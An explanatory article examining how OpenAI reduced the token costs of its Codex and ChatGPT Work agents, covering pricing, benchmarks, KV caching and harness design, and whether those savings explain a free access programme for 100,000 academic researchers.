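# How OpenAI cut the token costs of its agents, and whether that paid for free access for 100,000 researchers

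## The two announcements of 29 July 2026 and the claim that links them

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI announced in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* that it would give 100,000 academics free access to its most advanced models. The same day, it published an engineering post, *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency*, on how it had made those models, and the software agents that run on them, cheaper to operate. The technology news site The Next Web linked the two announcements in *OpenAI is giving 100,000 scientists free AI*, writing that "cheaper inference is what lets OpenAI give the models away."

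The claim is partly right. The savings are large by OpenAI's own figures, and a lower cost per answer makes free access less expensive to provide. But there is no good evidence that the savings were the deciding reason for the offer. OpenAI did not link the two in either announcement, and it had commercial reasons to attract scientists even at the old costs. By November 2026 it was also giving new participants its $20-a-month Plus plan, whereas earlier participants had received something close to the $200-a-month Pro plan. That change weakens the argument that Pro-level access had become cheap enough to give away.

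### Tokens, inference and agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, small pieces that are often only part of a word. A token is about three quarters of a word, by the rule of thumb in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (2026), so a 3,000-word article is roughly 4,000 tokens. AI companies also measure use in tokens. Large business customers pay for the tokens their employees use, while individual subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. Subscribers lose access when they reach a usage limit, as Tan (2026) explained in *Tech workers maxed out their AI use*.

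Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Given the words "The capital of France is", a model calculates in one pass that "Paris" is a likely next token. Each further token usually takes another pass, so a reply of 100 tokens needs about 100 passes. The example comes from Engineering Leadership's *How OpenAI Optimized AI Agents For Scale*, a newsletter interview with three of the OpenAI engineers behind the savings. Every pass takes time on expensive chips, which is why the number of tokens matters so much to the company running the model.

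Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which stops after answering, an agent keeps working. Gabriel Chua, an engineer at OpenAI, defines an agent as a model with instructions and tools, inside a program that can "execute tasks on your behalf" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Codex is OpenAI's agent for software work. If a programmer asks Codex to find out why a service failed, it might inspect the source code, search the history of recent releases, read incident reports, edit a file and run some tests. Each step can require a separate request to the model.

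ChatGPT Work offers the same kind of agent to people who don't write software. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) gives the example of a user who has it summarise a set of customer support requests, graph the main findings and put the graph on a slide. OpenAI intends academics to use it for tasks such as finding funding, preparing grant applications and reviewing literature.

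A model on its own only produces text, so it needs other software to open a file or run a test. That software is called the agent harness. It assembles the model's input, runs the tool specified in the model's output, adds the result to the input and sends everything back to the model, repeating until the task is finished. This loop can repeat dozens of times for a single user request, so an agent can use far more tokens than a conversation does. Engineering Leadership describes the model as deciding what to do and the harness as deciding how. Codex and ChatGPT Work share one harness, and OpenAI has published its code.

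### The terms of the free programme

OpenAI opened ChatGPT for Academic Researchers with 10,000 places for the summer of 2026 and planned to expand it to 100,000 through 2027. It named the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris as institutions that already had access at launch. Applicants had to work at a selected institution, verify their affiliation, and describe their current research and how they planned to use the models.

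Participants got ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex, together with the GPT-5.6 family of models, which OpenAI had made generally available on 9 July (*GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Sol is the largest model in the family, Terra the middle one and Luna the smallest and cheapest. Participants also got GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, a version of Sol for difficult questions and long-running tasks. (This is a model, not the ChatGPT Pro subscription.) OpenAI also promised "higher usage limits" but gave no figure in the announcement, which makes the cost of a seat hard to estimate.

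Each approved researcher could invite up to four collaborators from the same institution. OpenAI counts these collaborators toward the total of 100,000, so 20,000 approved researchers would fill the programme if each invited four people. Axios (*OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access*), SiliconANGLE and The Next Web all reported the invitations but left out the counting rule.

OpenAI does not train its models on participants' data by default. Axios left out the words "by default", which made the promise sound somewhat stronger than it was. Axios also pointed out that the programme does little for researchers who study AI itself. They have long asked for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a free ChatGPT account does not include them.

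The programme is part of OpenAI's commitment of more than $250 million to outside research through 2027. The commitment also covers NextGenAI, a $50 million initiative for research institutions, and OpenAI's work with the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much of the remaining $200 million or so it had set aside for the free seats, or whether it values a seat at what a customer would pay for it or at what it costs to run. Those two figures could differ widely.

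OpenAI estimated that 1.3 million people a week already used ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, sending about 8.4 million messages, or six or seven each. At its full size of 100,000 researchers, the programme would equal about one-thirteenth of that group, though it would presumably attract the heavier users.

### The engineering post

In its engineering post, OpenAI attributed its savings to changes in three layers: the models, inference and the harness. It had trained GPT-5.6 to take a more direct path through a task and so use fewer tokens. For inference, it had found ways to produce more tokens with the same hardware. It had also changed the harness so that agents would carry less unnecessary text from step to step and repeat less of their own work. GPT-5.6 Sol, working through Codex, did some of this engineering. The gains compound because a task needs fewer tokens and each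 token costs less to produce.

OpenAI does not mention the researcher programme in the post. Its closest remark is in the last paragraph, where it looks forward to passing its improvements on to users as "more widely available, cost-efficient intelligence". It also calls efficiency central to spreading the benefits of AI to everyone. These remarks are consistent with The Next Web's reading, but equally consistent with a price cut or higher limits for paying subscribers.

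In the researcher announcement, OpenAI says it is offering the free seats because a few companies and rich laboratories should not keep the benefits of advanced AI to themselves, but it does not explain how it can afford the seats.

### Where The Next Web got its facts

The Next Web credited three other outlets, including Axios for the free programme. OpenAI had briefed Axios before the launch and told its reporters that participants would get a year of access "roughly equivalent" to a $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro account. That comparison appears in neither The Next Web's article nor OpenAI's own announcement. The strongest version of the story, that falling costs let OpenAI give away a $200-a-month product, therefore combines The Next Web's argument with a figure from Axios.

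The Next Web took its material on agents from Hiner's *OpenAI's secret weapon underneath Codex*, an interview with OpenAI engineers and product leads in the newsletter The Deep View. That material included the comparison of the harness to an orchestra's conductor and the $20,000 monthly bills. The Next Web also repeated the interview's mistake of writing "GPT-5.5 Luna" for a model in the GPT-5.6 family.

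The Next Web, crediting the software news site The New Stack, wrote that GPT-5.6 had rewritten OpenAI's kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's mathematics on the chips, and that this had raised token efficiency by more than 15%. In its own post, OpenAI attributed a 20% reduction in serving costs, meaning what it spends to produce tokens, to the kernel work. It attributed the 15% gain to speculative decoding, a separate technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. The error doesn't weaken The Next Web's argument, because if anything it makes the savings look smaller than OpenAI reported.

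Every figure for the savings comes from OpenAI. Three outlets reported the figures, but they were repeating what the company had told them, so their agreement is little extra evidence that the figures are accurate.

### The backlash against tokenmaxxing

The Next Web made its argument in the context of a change of mood among business customers. "Tokenmaxxing", a fashion in early 2026, meant using as many tokens as possible, on the theory that heavy use of AI was a sign of a productive employee. Nvidia's chief executive said that something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 was not using $250,000 worth of tokens. A Meta employee built a dashboard that ranked the company's 250 heaviest users. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) reports that people competed for places on it by having agents do hours of research just to use up tokens.

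Uber then used up its annual budget for AI coding tools in four months and put a $1,500 monthly limit on employees. Walmart also set limits, and Amazon and Meta took down their leaderboards. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, said some clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. In The Philadelphia Inquirer, she gave the example of 20,000 developers who each cost $200 a month, for a total of $4 million a month that no manager had planned for.

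Token prices were falling throughout this period. The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’* had earlier reported that agents still tripled companies' AI bills, because they call a model over and over. A cheaper token does not help a customer much if the agent uses many more of them, so OpenAI had reason to work on the harness as well as the chips.

It is less clear how widespread the trouble was. Huang and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, talked to more than 50 business customers and concluded that the headlines were overblown. Budgets had become normal, but at many companies most employees came nowhere near their limits. They cited figures from Ramp, which handles business spending, showing that its median customer spent $136 a year per employee on AI, while a customer at the 99th percentile spent almost $90,000. The trouble was real,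 then, but it affected a small group of very heavy users, who also bring in most of the AI companies' revenue.

The Next Web called OpenAI's harness "a token furnace" and then said that some developers had run up bills of $20,000 a month, which could easily lead readers to blame Codex. Hiner had tied those bills to January and February 2026, when OpenClaw and other agents first took off. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people operate through messaging apps. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger created it independently of OpenAI, and Willison noted that by mid-February, less than three months after the first code appeared, 196,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it. OpenClaw's bills are good evidence that agents can be ruinously expensive at list price, but they are little evidence of how wasteful OpenAI's own harness was before OpenAI improved it.

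Steinberger joined OpenAI that February and later provided a more extreme case, this time using Codex. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reported usage of 603 billion tokens over 30 days in 7.6 million requests, or about 79,000 tokens per request. OpenAI covered the bill and treated it as research spending. The $1.3 million is the value of those tokens at OpenAI's list prices, which is different from what OpenAI spent to produce them.

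### The argument

"Generosity and cost control are the same strategy," The Next Web concluded. It argued that agents had become so expensive that customers were pulling back, and that OpenAI responded by making its agents finish tasks with fewer tokens and making the tokens cheaper to produce. By this reasoning, lower running costs mean OpenAI can afford to offer agents to people who pay nothing for them, both the 100,000 scientists and "the other 990 million ChatGPT users it wants on agents". (The 990 million figure is Hiner's, based on about a billion monthly ChatGPT users, 10 million of whom use Codex.) The Next Web said it expected some of those people to come to rely on the agents.

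The article reports sceptics' view that OpenAI will make researchers dependent on a capped allowance, learn from what they do and keep the most computing power for itself. It also warns that science could come to depend on one company's tools just as those tools get cheaper for the company to run.

This is sensible business reasoning, but The Next Web draws too strong a conclusion from it when it calls the cost-cutting "the reason the first is possible", the first being the free programme. That claim would need some evidence that OpenAI could not or would not have offered the seats at its earlier costs. The Next Web offers only the timing of the announcements and the fact that they suit each other commercially.

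The claim's own source, Hiner, suggests a different motive for the savings: OpenAI's engineers set to work because they had noticed a "growing token panic in the enterprise". Concern among paying customers would be reason enough to cut costs, even if no scientist ever received a free account. OpenAI may also have had a separate motive for the programme. SiliconANGLE pointed out that when a few members of a department start using ChatGPT, their colleagues may follow, and may then buy subscriptions or build software on OpenAI's paid services. If that was OpenAI's reasoning, the free seats were a marketing expense, and it might have been willing to pay for them even without the savings.

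## Tokens used, cost to serve and price charged

Whether the savings helped OpenAI afford the free seats depends on which of the three quantities people call "token cost" fell. Tokens per task is the amount of text a model reads and writes to finish one piece of work. The serving cost is what OpenAI spends on hardware and power to process those tokens. The list price is what OpenAI charges customers for them.

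A researcher with a free seat pays nothing for tokens, so OpenAI's expense is the number of tokens the researcher uses multiplied by the cost of serving each one. The list price doesn't affect that expense, but most of the headline figures for GPT-5.6 are list prices or costs calculated from them.

### How the three quantities come apart

In September 2026, OpenAI followed GPT-5.6 with a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol at the time. But when Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, gave both models the same programming tasks, Astra used a third as many tokens and cost $7.09 per task on average, about 15% more than Sol.

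Serving cost and list price can also move separately. On 30 July, the day after reporting the 20% reduction in its serving costs, OpenAI cut the price of Terra by 20% and the price of Luna by 80%, but left Sol's price alone. According to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Sol became cheaper only on 21 August, through a temporary promotion. The promotion applied to customers who pay by the token in dollars. OpenAI said in its rate card for large business customers that the amount of use included in its plans would stay the same.

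Competition also affects prices. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that price cuts often come months after a model's launch, but these came after three weeks. Cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to show that their models were worth the extra money. A company under that pressure might cut its prices even if its serving costs had not changed.

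### Why reading, rereading and writing cost different amounts

OpenAI charges one rate for text that a model processes for the first time, a much lower rate for text it has recently processed, and a much higher rate for text it generates. The rates differ because of how a language model handles a request.

The model first processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chips can process them in parallel in one large pass. For each token, the model calculates two sets of numbers at every layer, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to determine which parts of the text are relevant, then uses the corresponding values. The stored keys and values make up the KV (key-value) cache. If someone pastes in a long article and asks who wrote it, the model calculates the article's keys and values once and can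 reuse them while it answers.

Writing output is slower than reading input because each output token needs its own pass, which can't start until the model has chosen the previous token. In every pass the model reads the KV cache from memory and adds the new token's key and value. A single token needs little arithmetic, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. A thousand tokens of output therefore occupy the hardware for much longer than a thousand tokens of input. At launch, OpenAI charged six times as much for output as for input on all three GPT-5.6 models.

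If a new request begins with the same text as a recent one, OpenAI can reuse the stored keys and values instead of recalculating them. It charges a tenth of the normal input rate for these cached tokens. The discount matters a great deal for agents because they resend nearly the same text to the model at every step.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began charging 1.25 times the normal input rate for tokens that it stores in the cache for reuse. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) explained that stored tokens take up memory whether or not anyone uses them again. OpenAI's later prices fit this explanation. Storing a million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra costs $10 for 30 minutes and $20 for 12 hours, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

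The rates are prices, so they give only a rough idea of which tokens are expensive to process. OpenAI doesn't publish what it costs to serve any kind of token.

### Calculating the price of a task

OpenAI's rate card gives the formula for what a customer pays, with each rate in dollars per million tokens:

cost of a task = new input × input rate + cached input × cached-input rate + output × output rate

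Suppose Codex fixes a bug in 20 requests to Sol. Over those requests, Sol reads 100,000 new tokens, rereads 1,000,000 cached tokens and writes 20,000 tokens. OpenAI launched Sol at $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output. The new input costs $0.50, the cached input $0.50 and the output $0.60, for a total of $1.60. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists promotional rates of $4, $0.40 and $20. At those rates, each part costs $0.40 and the total is $1.20.

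At the launch prices, output makes up less than 2% of the tokens in this example but more than a third of the bill. Cached input makes up almost 90% of the tokens but less than a third of the bill. Without the discount for cached input, the task would cost $6.10. A total token count is therefore a poor guide to cost unless one also knows what kinds of token it includes.

This probably explains why each task cost about 15% more with GPT-6 Astra than with Sol. If Astra had used a third as many tokens of every kind, at two and a half times the price per token, each task would have cost about 17% less. Presumably Astra mainly reduced cached input, where there was least money to save.

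Real bills can include extra charges. Codex doesn't charge for storing text in the cache, but developers who connect their own software to the models do pay for it. If a request contains more than 272,000 input tokens, they also pay twice the usual rate for input and 1.5 times the usual rate for output.

The table below lists the GPT-5.6 models' prices per million tokens for new input, cached input and output, in that order. The last column applies these prices to the Codex example, assuming the smaller models would use as many tokens as Sol.

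| Model | From 9 July 2026 | From 30 July | From 21 August | Example task, at first and after the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5 / $0.50 / $30 | no change | $4 / $0.40 / $20 | $1.60, then $1.20 |
| Terra | $2.50 / $0.25 / $15 | $2 / $0.20 / $12 | no change | $0.80, then $0.64 |
| Luna | $1 / $0.10 / $6 | $0.20 / $0.02 / $1.20 | no change | $0.32, then about $0.06 |

### Sol's 54% saving in tokens

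Hiner reported that Sol needed 54% fewer output tokens per task than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, yet scored higher, in a benchmark called the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index.

The index measures how well an agent does software work. In July 2026 it combined three tests: DeepSWE (long software engineering tasks), Terminal-Bench (multi-step jobs at a computer's command line) and SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about how existing code works). According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, an agent attempts each task three times, and the three tests count equally toward its score.

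Artificial Analysis tested Sol in Codex, where it scored 80, and Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where it scored 77.2. The difference in tokens therefore reflects differences between Codex and Claude Code as well as between the models. It was measured at "max" reasoning, the setting at which a model works longest before answering. Sol's default setting for developers is medium, three levels lower, and the saving there could be larger or smaller.

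OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the 54% figure less precisely, telling CNBC that Sol was "54% more token efficient on agentic coding". Osmani, a software engineer who writes about AI coding tools, objected that Altman had not said what he was comparing Sol with. Altman's wording could also mean that Sol did 54% more work per token, in which case it would need only about 35% fewer tokens for the same work. But OpenAI wrote in its launch post that Sol used less than half as many output tokens as Fable 5, which supports Hiner's version.

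For estimating OpenAI's own costs, comparing Sol with the company's previous model, GPT-5.5, is more useful than comparing it with a competitor's. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broader set of tests that includes scientific reasoning and office work, Sol used about 15,000 output tokens per task and GPT-5.5 about 16,000, a saving of only about 6%. A scientist who switched from GPT-5.5 to Sol at its highest setting might use almost as many tokens as before.

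Sol scored 59 points to GPT-5.5's 55, and users can give up some of that lead to save tokens by choosing a lower reasoning setting. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Sol on low reasoning did better than GPT-5.5 on high in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. This would save OpenAI money on a free seat only if researchers choose the lower setting.

### Was Sol less than half the cost of Fable 5?

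OpenAI gave two different figures for how much less Sol cost than Fable 5 on the Coding Agent Index: about one-third less in its launch post of 9 July, and more than 50% less in its engineering post of 29 July. Artificial Analysis, which ran the tests, reported on 9 July that Sol cost about 40% less.

The small gap between a third and 40% is not surprising, since OpenAI estimated the costs in its launch post partly by simulation. "Less than half" is harder to explain. OpenAI had not changed Sol's price in the meantime. Artificial Analysis revised the index twice in July, but its version history lists only changes to how it scored the questions about code, which would not make the tasks cheaper. OpenAI may have confused the cost with another figure from its launch post, where "less than half" describes Sol's output tokens and the time it took. Until someone explains the difference, 40% is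 the best figure to use.

In at least one case, OpenAI understated its cost advantage. It estimated that Sol cost roughly half as much as Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis measured $1.04 per task for Sol and, according to The Decoder, $2.75 for Fable 5, which puts Sol at 38% of the cost.

All of these are costs to the customer. *Benchmarks de agentes de programación*, Artificial Analysis' results page for the coding index, describes its cost figures as what someone paying by the token would spend, excluding subscriptions. The figures don't show whether OpenAI made a profit or a loss on Sol.

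### Terra's half price and Luna's two 80% figures

OpenAI's claim that Terra performed as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price refers to list prices, and it holds up fairly well. Terra launched at $2.50 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for GPT-5.5, and scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 54.8. It did somewhat worse on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, solving 68.3% of the problems compared with GPT-5.5's 72.5%. But Artificial Analysis found that, at the launch prices, customers could always do at least as well for the same money by choosing a suitable reasoning setting on Sol or Luna.

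Two separate figures of 80% apply to Luna's price. Luna launched at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, 80% below Sol's $5 and $30. OpenAI repeated that comparison on 29 July, and it is the figure Hiner gave for the misnamed "GPT-5.5 Luna". The next day OpenAI cut Luna's own price by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20. Vaughan reported this cut in *GPT-5.6 Sol Rewrote Its Own Inference Stack*, and OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) confirms it. Luna was therefore 96% cheaper than Sol for the three weeks until Sol's promotion began.

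The price cut made Luna look far more efficient, although the number of tokens it used had not changed. In its launch post, OpenAI estimated that Luna could outperform Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam at about one-sixteenth of the cost, a saving of about 94%. On 30 July it put the saving at nearly 99%. The price cut accounts for the whole difference, since at a fifth of its original price Luna would cost about 1.3% as much as Fable 5.

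Something similar seems to lie behind OpenAI's figures for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The builder's guide gives the cost as $33.27 for GPT-5.5 and $1.33 for Luna, which scored almost the same. GPT-5.5 thus cost 25 times as much, and $5 is also exactly 25 times Luna's reduced input price of $0.20. The likeliest explanation is that the two models used about the same number of tokens and that the entire saving came from the price. (The guide describes $1.33 as Luna's cost at launch, but the arithmetic suggests that OpenAI used the reduced price.)

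Vaughan wrote that the 20% reduction in serving costs had enabled the new prices. That reduction may have helped but is far too small to account for an 80% price cut. OpenAI must have made larger, unquantified savings on Luna, accepted a smaller profit on each token, or both.

OpenAI connected the efficiency work to its price cuts, writing that it was "passing those gains on to customers" through lower prices for Luna and Terra and a faster version of Sol. It also made Luna and Terra count less against the limits of paid subscriptions, so subscribers could do more with the same plan. OpenAI wrote this one day after announcing the free seats, but did not mention them. The savings could also have helped to pay for the seats.

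### How OpenAI trained its models to use fewer tokens

OpenAI has disclosed little about the training. Apart from the remark about a more direct path, it wrote in the engineering post only that it optimises for both success and efficiency. One way to do this would be to reward the model for completing a task and penalise it for each token it used. The model would then gradually learn to avoid detours, such as opening unnecessary files or checking the same result twice. OpenAI hasn't said whether it does this, or how much lower a success rate it would accept in exchange for shorter answers. It has said that with every generation since GPT-5 it has aimed to handle longer tasks with fewer tokens.

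OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to write small programs that process the results of its tools. If an agent retrieves 100 company filings but needs only last year's, such a program can discard the rest before the model reads them. Otherwise, the model might have to read all 100, and the customer would pay for every token. Rogo, which makes AI for financial research, reported that this reduced its input tokens by 21% with no loss of quality. Lovable, which makes an app-building tool, found that GPT-5.6 used 35–48% fewer tool calls than the model before it. OpenAI chose these testimonials for its announcements, so the typical customer may have saved less.

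Users can still change how many tokens a model uses by choosing its reasoning setting. A higher setting usually makes the model write more tokens, but doesn't change the price of each one. With GPT-6 Astra, a task on the Intelligence Index cost $0.82 on the low setting and $3.26 on max, about four times as much.

### What the newer models cost

By late November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That is 60% less for input, and two-thirds less for output, than GPT-5.6 Sol cost at its launch in July. Luna's price fell faster. By the end of October, GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, about a tenth of what OpenAI had charged for the first Luna less than four months earlier.

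OpenAI's most capable model, however, became more expensive. Sol was the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, but in GPT-6 OpenAI placed Astra above it. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 for input and $40 for output, which is less than GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, but more than GPT-5.6 Sol ever cost.

OpenAI also raised the discount for cached input from 90% to 95% on both GPT-6.2 models, which particularly benefits agents. If it used the same numbers of tokens, the task in the Codex example would cost $0.50 on GPT-6.2 Sol and $2.00 on GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $3.00 on GPT-6 Astra.

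The newer models may use different numbers of tokens. OpenAI wrote that it had trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries, and the results on the coding index support this. But the benefit depends on the work. Astra at max cost about 60% more per task than Sol on the Intelligence Index, compared with about 15% more on the programming tasks. If scientists mostly ask for the kind of reasoning that the Intelligence Index tests, Astra's token savings will offset much less of its higher price than they do for programmers.

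## The agent harness and the cost of repeated work

In the bug-fixing example above, Codex read 100,000 new tokens but reread 1,000,000 old ones, because the harness resends the conversation at every step. OpenAI has cut the cost of this rereading by sending less text and reusing more of the computation for text the model has already processed. It has also sped up the connection between the harness and the model, which mainly saves time.

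### One turn, step by step

OpenAI calls everything from a user's request to the agent's final reply a "turn". In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explained how Codex handles a turn. Suppose a researcher asks Codex why a script for analysing survey data keeps crashing.

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains a definition of every tool the model can use, general instructions, rules about which files Codex may change, any instructions the researcher has saved, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the researcher's question.
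2. The model processes the prompt. Instead of answering, it outputs a tool call, in this case a command to open the script.
3. The harness runs the command on the researcher's computer. It then adds the model's reasoning, the tool call and the contents of the script to the end of the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt to the model, which might now ask to run the script and see the error message. The loop continues until the model writes a reply to the researcher without calling another tool.

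The harness has to send everything each time because the model retains nothing from earlier requests. If the third request contained only the error message, the model would have no record of what the researcher had asked, what the script contained or which tools it could use. If the researcher asks Codex to fix the crash after the final reply, the harness sends the entire conversation so far along with the new request.

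Even a trivial message can therefore involve a lot of text. In *Why does Cursor consume an absurd amount of cache read tokens?*, a thread on the forum of the coding agent Cursor, one person reported that typing only "hi" used 171 new tokens and 47,499 cached ones.

### What the repetition costs

Suppose the first prompt is 20,000 tokens long, each step adds 3,000 tokens, and the task takes 30 requests. The second request contains 23,000 tokens, the third 26,000 and the last 107,000. The total input is:

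30 × 20,000 + 3,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 29) = 600,000 + 1,305,000 = 1,905,000 tokens

Only 107,000 of these tokens are new, and the other 94% are repeats. The total also grows much faster than the number of requests. At 60 requests, it would be 6.5 million tokens, more than three times as many.

These numbers are close to those of real tasks. Unreal Labs' *Unreal Agent* (2026) reports that Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, averaged 30 requests and 2.19 million input tokens per attempt on DeepSWE, a software engineering test.

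At Sol's launch prices, the input in the example would cost $9.53 at the full rate, or $1.43 with the 90% discount for cached tokens. About 90 cents of that $1.43 is for repeated text, so the repeated text still costs more than the new material.

Cursor's usage data show a similar pattern. Gergely reported in *The Pulse* that cached input made up 90% of its tokens and output only 0.6%. Without caching, the whole bill would be four or five times higher, because about 7% of the tokens were new input, which is charged at the full rate either way. Gergely wrote that costs would be ten times higher, but that is true only of the cached tokens. The whole bill rises by a similar ratio in slides from UT Austin, which estimate that one run of Anthropic's Claude costs $22.97 with caching and $130.68 without.

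### Why one early change is expensive

OpenAI can reuse the KV cache only for the part of a prompt that exactly matches the beginning of an earlier one. The keys and values for each token depend on all the tokens before it. If a word near the beginning changes, the stored keys and values for everything after it are no longer correct, and the model has to process that text again even though the text itself is the same.

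The order of the prompt therefore matters. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, the company's hidden instructions come first, then the tool definitions, the developer's instructions and finally the conversation. So a change to a tool definition is about the most expensive change a harness can make.

In the example, the 20th request contains 77,000 tokens. Normally 74,000 of them are cached and 3,000 are new, and the input costs about 5 cents. If the harness has just reworded a tool definition near the top, the model must process almost the whole prompt from scratch, which costs about 39 cents. Later requests can use the cache again if the new wording stays the same. But if something near the top changed with every request, such as the current time, almost nothing would come from the cache, and the input for the whole task would again cost about $9.50.

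Bolin wrote that Codex had a bug of this kind when it first supported MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. Codex didn't list the tools in a consistent order, so the text of the prompt changed even when the tools hadn't, and OpenAI couldn't reuse its earlier work.

The harness now always lists tools in the same order. It also treats the conversation as append-only, adding new text at the end and never editing what is already there. For instance, if a user moves to a different folder halfway through a task, Codex leaves the old folder's name in place and adds a message with the new one.

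OpenAI keeps permission settings out of the tool definitions for the same reason. Users can choose which actions need their approval, and may change these settings during a task. If a tool's definition included the current setting, every change would alter the top of the prompt. Instead, the harness applies the setting when it runs the tool.

These three measures save money because more of the prompt's tokens come from the cache, and they save time because the model can start its reply sooner. They don't reduce the number of tokens in the prompt. OpenAI wrote that they contribute to "high overall prompt-cache hit rates" in Codex and ChatGPT Work, but didn't give the rates. Caldwell and U (2026), in *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot*, reported that about 94% of input came from the cache when GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, used Anthropic's models. That is the same share as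 in the worked example.

Stored text also expires. For its older models, OpenAI by default discarded it after five to ten minutes without a request, so a user who took a coffee break could return to an empty cache. GitHub switched to a setting that can keep the text for up to 24 hours, and the share of input that came from the cache rose tenfold for GPT-5.4 requests made 40 to 60 minutes after the previous one. From GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI guarantees the cached rate for at least 30 minutes. It may keep text for longer, but if an academic returns to a conversation after a long seminar, OpenAI could still have to process all of it again.

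### Sending less text

The other way to reduce the cost of repetition is to keep unnecessary text out of the prompt. A tool definition contains the tool's name, a description and a detailed list of the inputs it accepts. A user who connects Codex to a calendar, a reference manager and several databases might add dozens of definitions, most of them irrelevant to any given task.

OpenAI's solution is deferred discovery. The model at first receives only a short description of each optional tool, and it loads the full definition when it needs that tool. The harness treats skills (saved instructions for particular kinds of work) and plugins the same way. The full definitions go at the end of the prompt, so loading one doesn't invalidate the cache.

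If deferred discovery removed 5,000 tokens from the first prompt in the example, it would save 150,000 tokens over 30 requests, or about 8% of the total. The input would cost about 10 cents (7%) less. The percentage saved in money is slightly smaller because most of the removed tokens would have come from the cache at a discount.

GitHub's results with OpenAI's models were similar. For four days, it compared Copilot users who had deferred loading with users who didn't. The median user's total tokens per session were 9% lower with the feature on GPT-5.4 and 11% lower on GPT-5.5. GitHub had just started charging customers by usage, so it had good reason to show that it was keeping their bills down, but this comparison is stronger evidence than most companies in this field provide.

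OpenAI also limits a tool's output to 10,000 tokens unless the model asks for a different limit. An oversized result can be expensive because the harness sends it again with every later request. Suppose that after the fifth request in the example, Codex opened a log file of 50,000 tokens. Without the limit, the extra 40,000 tokens would appear in each of the 25 remaining requests. That would add a million tokens and 68 cents to the task, raising its input cost by almost half. However, the harness might cut off the line that explains the crash, and the model would then need another request to find it.

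Shorter prompts may also reduce the number of output tokens, which are the most expensive kind. OpenAI wrote that irrelevant material distracts the model and causes unnecessary reasoning, though it gave no measurements.

If a conversation still grows too long, Codex compacts it, replacing the history with a much shorter version that preserves the main points. Compaction is an exception to the append-only rule, so the next request can reuse less of the cache. OpenAI's caching guide notes that compaction can still save money because later requests are shorter.

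The same trade-off applies to harnesses that delete old material, and deleting a lot at once helps. *How To Cut Browser Agent Costs 76x with Smart Cache Design* (Cross, 2026) reported that the software company Asana cut one agent's estimated cost from at least $36.21 to $0.47 per run by using an append-only history and removing screenshots from it 20 at a time.

### A faster connection

Until this year, Codex sent the full text of the conversation to OpenAI's servers with every request. The servers had to check the text, run safety tests on it and convert it into tokens before the model could start. Most of this work repeated what they had done a few seconds earlier.

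Yu and Nathan (2026), in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, described the replacement, a WebSocket connection that stays open so the harness doesn't have to start a new exchange for each request. Meanwhile, OpenAI's server keeps the conversation in memory, already converted into tokens. The harness sends only the new material, such as the output of the last tool, with a reference to the previous response. InfoQ found that by the ninth step of a task, the older method sent almost ten times as much data per request as the WebSocket. By the 30th request in the worked example, it would send about 36 times as much.

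Bolin explained in January that Codex still sent the whole conversation with each request because some customers don't allow OpenAI to store their data, and storing the conversation on a server seemed incompatible with that. The WebSocket version avoids the problem by keeping the conversation only in temporary memory.

The change mainly saves time. The model still processes the full prompt, so the number of tokens stays the same. OpenAI saves some work on its ordinary processors, but Bolin wrote that running the model generally costs far more than sending the data.

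OpenAI's engineers told Engineering Leadership that sending only new data had made agents roughly 40% faster from start to finish. OpenAI's developer guide, *WebSocket mode*, gives this as an upper limit, "up to roughly 40%", for tasks with at least 20 tool calls. When GitHub introduced the same connection in Copilot, the median time to complete a turn fell by 12–14%, depending on the model.

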